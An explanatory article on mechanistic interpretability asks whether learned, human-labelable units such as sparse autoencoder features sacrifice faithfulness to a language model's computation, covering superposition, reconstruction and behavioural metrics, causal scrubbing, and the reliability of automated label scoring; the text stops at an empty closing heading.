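# Is There a Trade-off Between Human-Describable Units and Faithfulness to a Model's Computation?

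## Why researchers replace neurons with learned units

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. An explanation has to divide the network's activity into parts that a person can understand, and it also has to be true of what the network does. A printout of every number in the network would be accurate, but no one could learn anything from reading it. A short story about "the part that handles grammar" may be easy to follow and still be wrong. Since about 2023, researchers have put much of their effort into training new parts, or units, that people can label. Researchers still dispute whether this makes explanations less faithful to the network's computation.

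### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many experiments use, the list has 768 entries. Much of the field's vocabulary ("direction", "angle", "length") comes from picturing this list as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions.

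Each layer has two modules. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single token. Neither module overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, the activation after layer $\ell$ is the starting list plus everything added so far:

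$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. All the modules read from it and write to it.

Neurons are in the MLP, which expands the residual stream's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple function to each number separately, and maps the result back. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the function acts on each number separately, there is reason to treat each number as a unit, and these units are the neurons. The residual stream has no comparable function acting on its individual numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that read from the space, and get a model that behaves identically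 but has different coordinates. So there is little reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to mean anything by itself.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes. Neurons are still hard to use as units of explanation because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called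 monosemantic.

Conversely, a concept may have no neuron of its own. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among their twenty strongest examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. Yet the model did carry information about Arabic script, spread over many neurons.

According to the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in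 opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The false readings would add up and ruin the representation if several features were usually active together, but rare features seldom coincide, and a function such as the ReLU can remove the small readings. Larger spaces can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. When there are many more feature directions than neurons, each neuron has to be partly aligned with many of them, so it appears polysemantic.

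Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues show how this can happen using a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the network predicts that case perfectly and otherwise gives the other three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two contexts, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better, with a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The same group trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time,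 which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still hard to interpret. They gave up on changing the network and looked for better units in one that was already trained.

### The sparse autoencoder

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool most later work builds on. An SAE is a small second network trained on the language model's activations without changing the model.

An activation $x$ first passes through the encoder, which computes one strength for each feature in a large dictionary:

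$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Each feature has its own row of weights in $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the ReLU sets the feature's strength to zero when the weighted sum is negative. The result $z$ is the sparse code. It is much longer than the activation (Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features for 512 neurons), but nearly all its entries are zero. The number of nonzero entries is its L0, which researchers usually report as an average over tokens. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work found the most interpretable features at an L0 between 20 and 200.

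The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ in activation space, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make one quantity small, the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

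The penalty $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths. Penalising L0 would be more direct, but L0 is a count that changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of each direction $d_i$ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

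*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides the squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, which makes errors comparable across models. One minus that ratio is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average.

To see the effect of $\lambda$, suppose an activation consists of two features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 0.4, and the dictionary already contains both directions. The loss is then lowest when each feature's coefficient equals its true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative.

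| Setting | Strong feature | Weak feature | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.02 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |

Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.8, the weak feature switches off because the penalty for keeping it outweighs the error it removes. At $\lambda = 1$, the error is about twenty times what it was at 0.2. A real encoder does somewhat worse because the same weights have to serve every activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in dictionaries for a real model, where reconstruction was less accurate when the sparsity coefficient was larger.

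More than half of the 0.41 comes from the strong feature, which the penalty has shrunk from 3 to 2.5. This shrinkage is a known defect of the penalty, and Gao and colleagues remove it with a variant called TopK. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. As the last row of the table shows, this fixes L0 in advance and doesn't shrink the remaining strengths, but the weak feature is still missing.

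### What the loss leaves out

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. It uses sparsity as a proxy for human understanding and reconstruction as a proxy for what the network's later layers do with the activation, but it measures neither directly. Researchers rely on these proxies because, as Karvonen and colleagues explain, nobody has a list of a language model's true features to train against. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) observe in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that the usual evaluation looks at sparsity and squared error, with interpretability "left implicit".

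Sparsity is a reasonable stand-in for interpretability up to a point. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations equally well, and preferring sparse codes helps to single one out. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the network's own features are rarely active, so a sparse code has some chance of finding them. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, places the best interpretability at intermediate sparsity, since too little sparsity mixes features together.

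Too much sparsity can distort the features. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of "pig" and "mammal". If each concept has its own feature, every mention of a pig activates both. Fewer features activate if the "pig" feature represents both concepts and the "mammal" feature represents only mammals other than pigs. This effect, called feature absorption, can produce a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the tokens it should and misses an arbitrary 5%.

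A dictionary could score perfectly on both stand-ins, reconstruction and sparsity, without explaining anything about the network. Gao and colleagues, who write that these are "not the ultimate objective", imagine an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token. It could give every possible activation its own entry, so reconstruction would be perfect and L0 would be 1.

Reconstruction error is also an imperfect proxy for the computation because it doesn't depend on how later layers use a feature. In the worked case, dropping the weak feature adds 0.16 to the error whether the later layers ignore that feature or depend on it entirely. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a feature's effect on squared error may not reflect how much it matters to the network's output, so an SAE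 may devote its capacity to patterns in the data that the network hardly uses. Even a perfect reconstruction would cover only the activations that the network's weights act on, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a dictionary of activations leaves the mechanisms themselves undescribed.

### Labels, ablation and steering

Training does not determine what a feature means or whether the network uses it, so researchers investigate both afterwards. A newly trained feature is only a direction and a row of weights. To label it, Cunningham and colleagues collected passages on which the feature was active and had GPT-4 write a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". They then scored the description by how well a language model could use it to predict the feature's activity on other text.

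Researchers ablate a unit by fixing it at zero or at its average value and measuring what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the token "s" fell most, as expected if the feature helps complete words like "let's". To steer a model, researchers set a feature to a chosen strength and let the model continue the text. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they gave the model a row of counting numbers and pinned the feature at its highest observed value, the effect on the model's text matched the label. The SAE was not trained on the model's outputs, so this is evidence that the feature reflects more than a pattern in the data.

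Such experiments need some care with the reconstruction error. If a researcher edits the code and feeds the decoder's output back into the network, the edit and the error arrive together. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend adding only the decoded change to the original activation:

$$x' = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

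In the worked case at $\lambda = 1$, ablating the strong feature this way turns the activation (3, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.4). Feeding back the decoder's output instead would give (0, 0), which removes the weak feature too, even though the ablation targeted only the strong one.

### The candidate units

SAE features are the most familiar learned units, but researchers have tried several alternatives. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, so that its features stand in for the layer's computation. Some researchers train the language model itself under constraints, such as keeping most of its weights at zero, hoping to make its own parts readable. Others have a language model describe an activation in ordinary sentences instead of using a dictionary.

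Researchers can also still use ordinary neurons and weights as the units of explanation. Barez and colleagues point to recent findings that the wide hidden layer of the MLP is more interpretable than the residual stream it reads from. An explanation in terms of neurons has no reconstruction error, because the neurons are already part of the network. But some neurons are still hard to describe, such as the one that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text.

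## Three things "faithful to the computation" can mean

Researchers who call an explanation faithful may mean that it reconstructs the model's activations (activation faithfulness), preserves the model's outputs (behavioural faithfulness), or follows the model's intermediate steps (mechanistic faithfulness). An explanation can have one kind of faithfulness and lack another. For example, an explanation in terms of a network's own neurons has no reconstruction error, but a researcher can still be wrong about what those neurons do. Using readable units might therefore reduce one kind of faithfulness a lot and another only a little.

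### Activations and outputs

The usual measure of activation faithfulness is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. To test an SAE for this, researchers replace the activation $x$ at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, run the remaining layers, and compare the predictions with the original model's.

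A reconstruction can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with variances 99 and 1, and the later layers use only the second to choose the next token. A dictionary that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and always outputs the mean for the second has an FVE of 0.99, but it removes all the information the later layers use. A dictionary that does the reverse has an FVE of 0.01 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Only an FVE of exactly 1 guarantees the same outputs, because the later layers then receive the same activations.

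The most direct way to compare two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the spliced model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero when the two predictions are identical, and its unit is the nat. Researchers also report "loss recovered". A language model's loss on a token is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Loss recovered places the spliced model on a scale between the original model and one in which the activation is missing altogether, usually because researchers have set it to zero:

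$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the loss is 2.5 for the original model, 12.0 for the ablated one and 2.8 for the spliced one. The SAE then recovers $9.2/9.5$, or 96.8%, of the loss, but the remaining 0.3 nats are still a substantial loss of quality. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It rises from 12.2 to 16.4, an increase of 35%.

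The percentage is high because the ablated model is so bad. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so a loss of 12.0 is worse than chance. If a less damaging ablation gave a loss of 5.0, the same SAE would score 88%.

Loss recovered can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 80% in one passage and 20% in another, while the spliced model gives it 20% in the first and 80% in the second. In each passage, both models give the remaining probability to the same wrong token. The average loss is the same, so the SAE scores 100%, even though the KL divergence between the two models' predictions is 0.83 nats in each passage.

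### Intermediate steps

A model's outputs alone don't show how it computed them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

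Mechanistic faithfulness rules out this kind of imitation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call it explanatory faithfulness, require an explanation that someone could run step by step. It is faithful to the extent that its intermediate value $s_i$ at each layer $i$ matches the model's activation $x_i$ on inputs from a stated distribution. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the requirement to every component. Someone with only the explanation should be able to rebuild each component to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. This excludes true but empty descriptions, such as "a mathematical function", which don't help anyone rebuild the component. The paper also points out that limiting the error in the final output, measured by squared distance or KL divergence, guarantees only behavioural faithfulness.

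Values can match on ordinary inputs by coincidence or correlation, so researchers also change an intermediate value and check whether the effects are the ones they expected. The simplest such interventions are ablations, which researchers often use to test a circuit, a subset of units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if ablating everything outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. Passing this test shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that each part does what researchers believe it does.

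The results also depend heavily on how researchers ablate. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of silencing attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module, in a model that copies text. One silences each head before the module mixes the heads' outputs, and the other, a naive method, does not. The heads' measured effects were essentially uncorrelated across the two methods ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

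### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a much more demanding test. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of simple calculations and states which part of the network performs each one. The explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. In an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), if a unit detects whether the input is even, its activation on one even number should work just as well on another.

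Redwood Research works through a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, part D works out whether either check succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. When the input is (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. So can the second and third numbers that feed into A, since A should depend only on the first. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps together, working back from the output and choosing the replacements at random. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do about as well as before. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the damage as a difference in expected loss, with $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over inputs:

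$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_{\text{scrubbed}}(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x))\right]$$

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The researchers made one claim about what three attention heads check, such as whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and two more about where those heads get their information. They scored the claims on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss after they shuffle the correct answers. Combining the first claim with one of the other two recovered 88% of performance, and combining it with the other recovered 84%. All three together recovered 72%. In a second model, a simple account of the heads that continue repeated sequences recovered only 35%, but this rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow along several more paths.

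The fall to 72% matters for the trade-off because a more specific explanation permits more swaps, and so has more chances to fail. An explanation that treats every detail of every activation as important permits no swaps, so it would score 100% while explaining nothing. A causal scrubbing score therefore means little without some idea of how specific the explanation is.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, and that in early results one of the method's two conditions was already much harder to meet than ordinary ablation with average values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests. The strictest, full causal abstraction, also requires the intermediate values to agree after every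 intervention, while causal scrubbing checks only the final output.

The test can also pass a wrong explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, it cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. One of the method's developers later wrote that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the percentages, and that the poor scores had led the team to give up interpretability research within months.

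### Plausible explanations

People can find an explanation convincing without any of these tests. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this plausibility and warns against confusing it with faithfulness, which it defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model's answer, but instead highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

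Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also think models whose designers call them inherently interpretable need the same tests as any other model. The same caution applies to SAE features, because a label can describe perfectly when a feature is active without being evidence that the model uses that feature.

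### Does every explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". If she is right, the trade-off is unavoidable, because anything simple enough to understand would have to misrepresent the model somewhere. Her argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that people can understand and that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.
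2. If the explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would be equal to the black box.
3. People could then use the explanation alone, and the black box would have been understandable all along.
4. But the black box is too complicated for anyone to understand.
5. So the explanation is unfaithful somewhere.

The second step is the weakest, because it treats leaving something out as getting something wrong. The sentence "This network adds up partial products" can be true without giving any of the network's weights. Geiger (2025) describes the algorithms that mechanistic interpretability researchers look for as "faithful simplifications" of a network's details, and that phrase is not contradictory.

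The third step is also doubtful, because the same computation can be hard to read in one form and easy to read in another. A random transformation of the kind Elhage and colleagues describe would make a readable network's individual numbers meaningless, and undoing it would make the network readable again without any loss of faithfulness. Gauderis and colleagues propose looking for similar transformations that split a model into simpler parts without changing its function.

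The distinction between omission and error does not help when researchers run the explanation in place of the model. If an SAE misses a weak feature, the reconstruction has a zero in that direction, and the later layers compute with the zero. Rudin's worry still applies, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its user may not know when. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect any approximation to go wrong on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, than reject it because of a counterexample.

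### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can seem faithful on some inputs and unfaithful on others. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. The researchers simplified these lists, either by compressing them into a few dimensions or by replacing each with the nearest of a set of typical examples, and then ran the simplified model alongside the original.

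With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model deviated considerably. With eight dimensions, it did poorly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which the original could handle. The researchers also tried making the head attend only to its top-scoring bracket. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone studying it would have overestimated how well the original handled those cases.

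Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. But they found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

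Their likely explanation is that compression keeps whatever varies most in the training data, while the model may depend on a weaker feature to handle new cases. A high FVE can hide a behavioural failure for the same reason. The models were small and the researchers simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in a large model is uncertain. They suspected that simplifying a whole circuit might make the gaps larger. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* later cited the result as one reason to check that a plausible circuit reflects what the model does.

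### When two methods give the same answers

An explanation that correctly predicted the model's behavior on every new input would pass Friedman and colleagues' test. In an online discussion of cross-layer transcoders (sparse dictionaries whose features can write to the outputs of several layers), Jacob Drori and Georg Lange disagreed about whether such an explanation could still be unfaithful. Lange and his co-authors had found that a cross-layer transcoder could reproduce a small network's outputs while skipping one of the network's steps. Drori suggested that faithfulness was really about matching the model on inputs unlike the training data. Lange replied that two circuits could agree even on those inputs and still differ inside, as two models do if they multiply perfectly by different methods. Drori said he would not argue about definitions, but he cared about unfaithfulness only insofar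 as it led to wrong predictions on such inputs.

Suppose a model works out 14 × 12 by adding 14 twelve times, with running totals of 14, 28, 42 and so on up to 168. A researcher believes it uses long multiplication, which adds 14 × 2 = 28 to 14 × 10 = 140. If both methods always give the right answer, the model's answers will never reveal the researcher's mistake. The explanation then has no flaw that matters by Drori's standard, but it is unfaithful by Lange's.

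Looking for the expected intermediate values wouldn't expose the mistake either, because 28 and 140 both appear among the running totals, but an intervention would. After five additions the total is 70, which has no counterpart in long multiplication, so replacing it should make no difference if the model is doing long multiplication. But if the researcher replaces it with 45, the total at the same point in 9 × 12, the model adds the remaining seven 14s and answers 143 instead of 168.

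Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They did not endorse this assumption, and Lange's example contradicts it. Drori's standard does not need it, since he was not claiming that the two multipliers work alike. His standard is also practical, because researchers can apply it without knowing the model's true mechanism. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a similar test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). They edited prompts and asked AI agents to predict how a language model's behaviour would change. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

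Lange's standard is the relevant one for someone who wants to edit a model's intermediate steps, because an edit aimed at a step the model doesn't have will go wrong. The mechanism also matters for prediction when researchers haven't tested the inputs on which different mechanisms would give different outputs. A real transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of additions in sequence in a single pass. A model that relied on repeated addition would fail on 14 × 1,000, where long multiplication needs only a few steps. A researcher who had tested only small numbers and thought the model used long multiplication would expect the right answer.

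## What makes a unit describable, and how that is scored

"Describable" is as ambiguous as "faithful". Researchers who call a unit interpretable may mean that it has a short label, that it is monosemantic (responds to a single concept), that it is rarely active, or that it belongs to a small circuit. A good SAE feature often has all four properties, so people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the others. The most common describability score tests only the label.

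### Four properties that can come apart

A polysemantic unit can have a short label. For example, "HTTP requests or Korean text" could accurately describe a neuron that responds to both. Conversely, the "starts with S" feature responds to one concept, but it misses an arbitrary 5% of the tokens that start with S, so an accurate label would have to list the exceptions.

Whether a unit has a short label also depends on what the label is meant to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. One word is enough to describe its effect on the output, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

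A feature for English text would have a short label and respond to one concept, yet it would be active on most tokens of an English book. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which features of a small model's SAE carry information about whether a film review is positive. The most informative one was active on 74% of the inputs. Enkhbayar examined only the 512 most active features, so the result shows that informative features can be active often, not that they usually are. A rare feature can still be polysemantic, for example if it responds to two unrelated words that each occur once in a million tokens.

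A circuit's size depends on how many units a behaviour involves, so making each unit easier to describe can make the circuit larger. Suppose a dictionary replaces its "river" feature with 500 features for individual rivers. Each new feature is rarer and has a more precise label, but a circuit for rivers in general may now need all 500. Karvonen and colleagues saw signs of this when they enlarged dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The labels generally got better, but with most SAE designs, ablating a fixed number of features removed a concept less effectively.

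### How language models write and test labels

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers use language models to label them. The procedure that Paulo and colleagues developed has four steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Show the passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
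4. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, and ask it to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. The last step has several versions. In "simulation", the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token. In "detection", it only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, so a label can pass if it names the right kind of text but the wrong word. In "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

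Paulo and colleagues added a test for features like the "reputation" one. They steer the model with the feature, then measure how much more probability a language model assigns to the label when given the steered text instead of the model's ordinary text. Unlike the other versions, this tests the feature's effect on the output.

The autointerp score in SAEBench is a form of detection. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 features that are active at least occasionally and have GPT-4o-mini label them. The judge then receives 14 passages for each feature. Two are the passages that activate it most strongly, two are sampled with a probability proportional to the feature's strength, and ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy:

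$$\text{autointerp score} = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_m = y_m\right]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active in passage $m$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree. An SAE's score is the average over its features.

Because most of the passages are random, a high score is less impressive than it looks. If none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, a score of 0.71. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average of 0.839 for an SAE from Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. That is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score.

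### A label that is right 40% of the time

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. The 100 strongest activations are all about rivers, but only 300 of the other 900 are. A language model that is shown only the strongest examples will label the feature "rivers". That label fits every example the model was shown, but only 400 of the 1,000 activations, or 40%.

The label's score depends on how researchers choose the test passages. Suppose a feature's 100 strongest activations have strength 10 and the rest have strength 1, and the judge answers "yes" whenever a passage is about a river. Suppose also that the random passages don't mention rivers and don't activate the feature.

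| Test passages | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 100 strongest activations | 100% |
| All 1,000 activations | 40% |
| SAEBench's mix of 14 | 95% |
| 50 activations drawn evenly, 50 inactive passages | 70% |

In the SAEBench mix, the judge is right about the ten random passages and the two strongest ones. Each of the other two, sampled in proportion to strength, has a 68% chance of being about a river, so the judge gets 13.4 out of 14 right on average. The label therefore scores 95% even though it fails to explain 60% of the feature's activity. The test would also rarely reveal that the feature doesn't activate for half of all rivers, because few random passages are about rivers.

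Paulo and colleagues found the same problem in real features. Labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but did not cover a feature's full range of activity. Sampling evenly across the range sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative.

### Features of untrained networks

If a high score showed that an SAE had found something the network learned, SAEs for untrained networks should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the original models and on several randomised versions. One version replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. A second did the same but kept the trained embeddings,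 the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the start of the network. A third used the weights the model had before training.

As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. This is plausibly because a random network still gives each token a fairly distinctive activation, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words, and such features are very easy to label.

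Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features became less specific to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract concepts. So the trained and random models had different features, but the average score did not reflect the difference.

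### Dictionaries that are nearly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They started with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 active features from a set of 3,200. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20.

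When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reached an FVE of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 despite an FVE of about 0.67.

On real activations, mainly from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped ones. One had random feature directions that could not change during training. Another had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine the inputs that activate each feature. In the third, which they call "soft-frozen", the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical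 directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as the ordinary ones. For one design at an L0 of 160, the soft-frozen SAE had an FVE of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary one. For another design, the autointerp scores were 0.88 and 0.90, on a balanced test where guessing would give 0.5. The soft-frozen SAEs also did about as well at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

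These results are less damaging than the phrase "random baseline" suggests, because the soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was perpendicular to it. The fully frozen SAEs did clearly worse, with an FVE of about 0.6, and only about 30% of the features with random encoder weights had an autointerp score above 0.7. Still, a score that barely differs between a normal SAE and a heavily constrained one is a poor guide to smaller differences.

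Chanin's audit of SAEBench supports this. Scoring the same SAE five times gave nearly identical results, and a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would be enough to rule out scoring noise. But when Chanin trained four similar SAE variants three times each, the autointerp score did not reliably distinguish them. Chanin could not check the score against synthetic data, because synthetic features have no meaning in language for a label to describe.

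### Labels and usefulness

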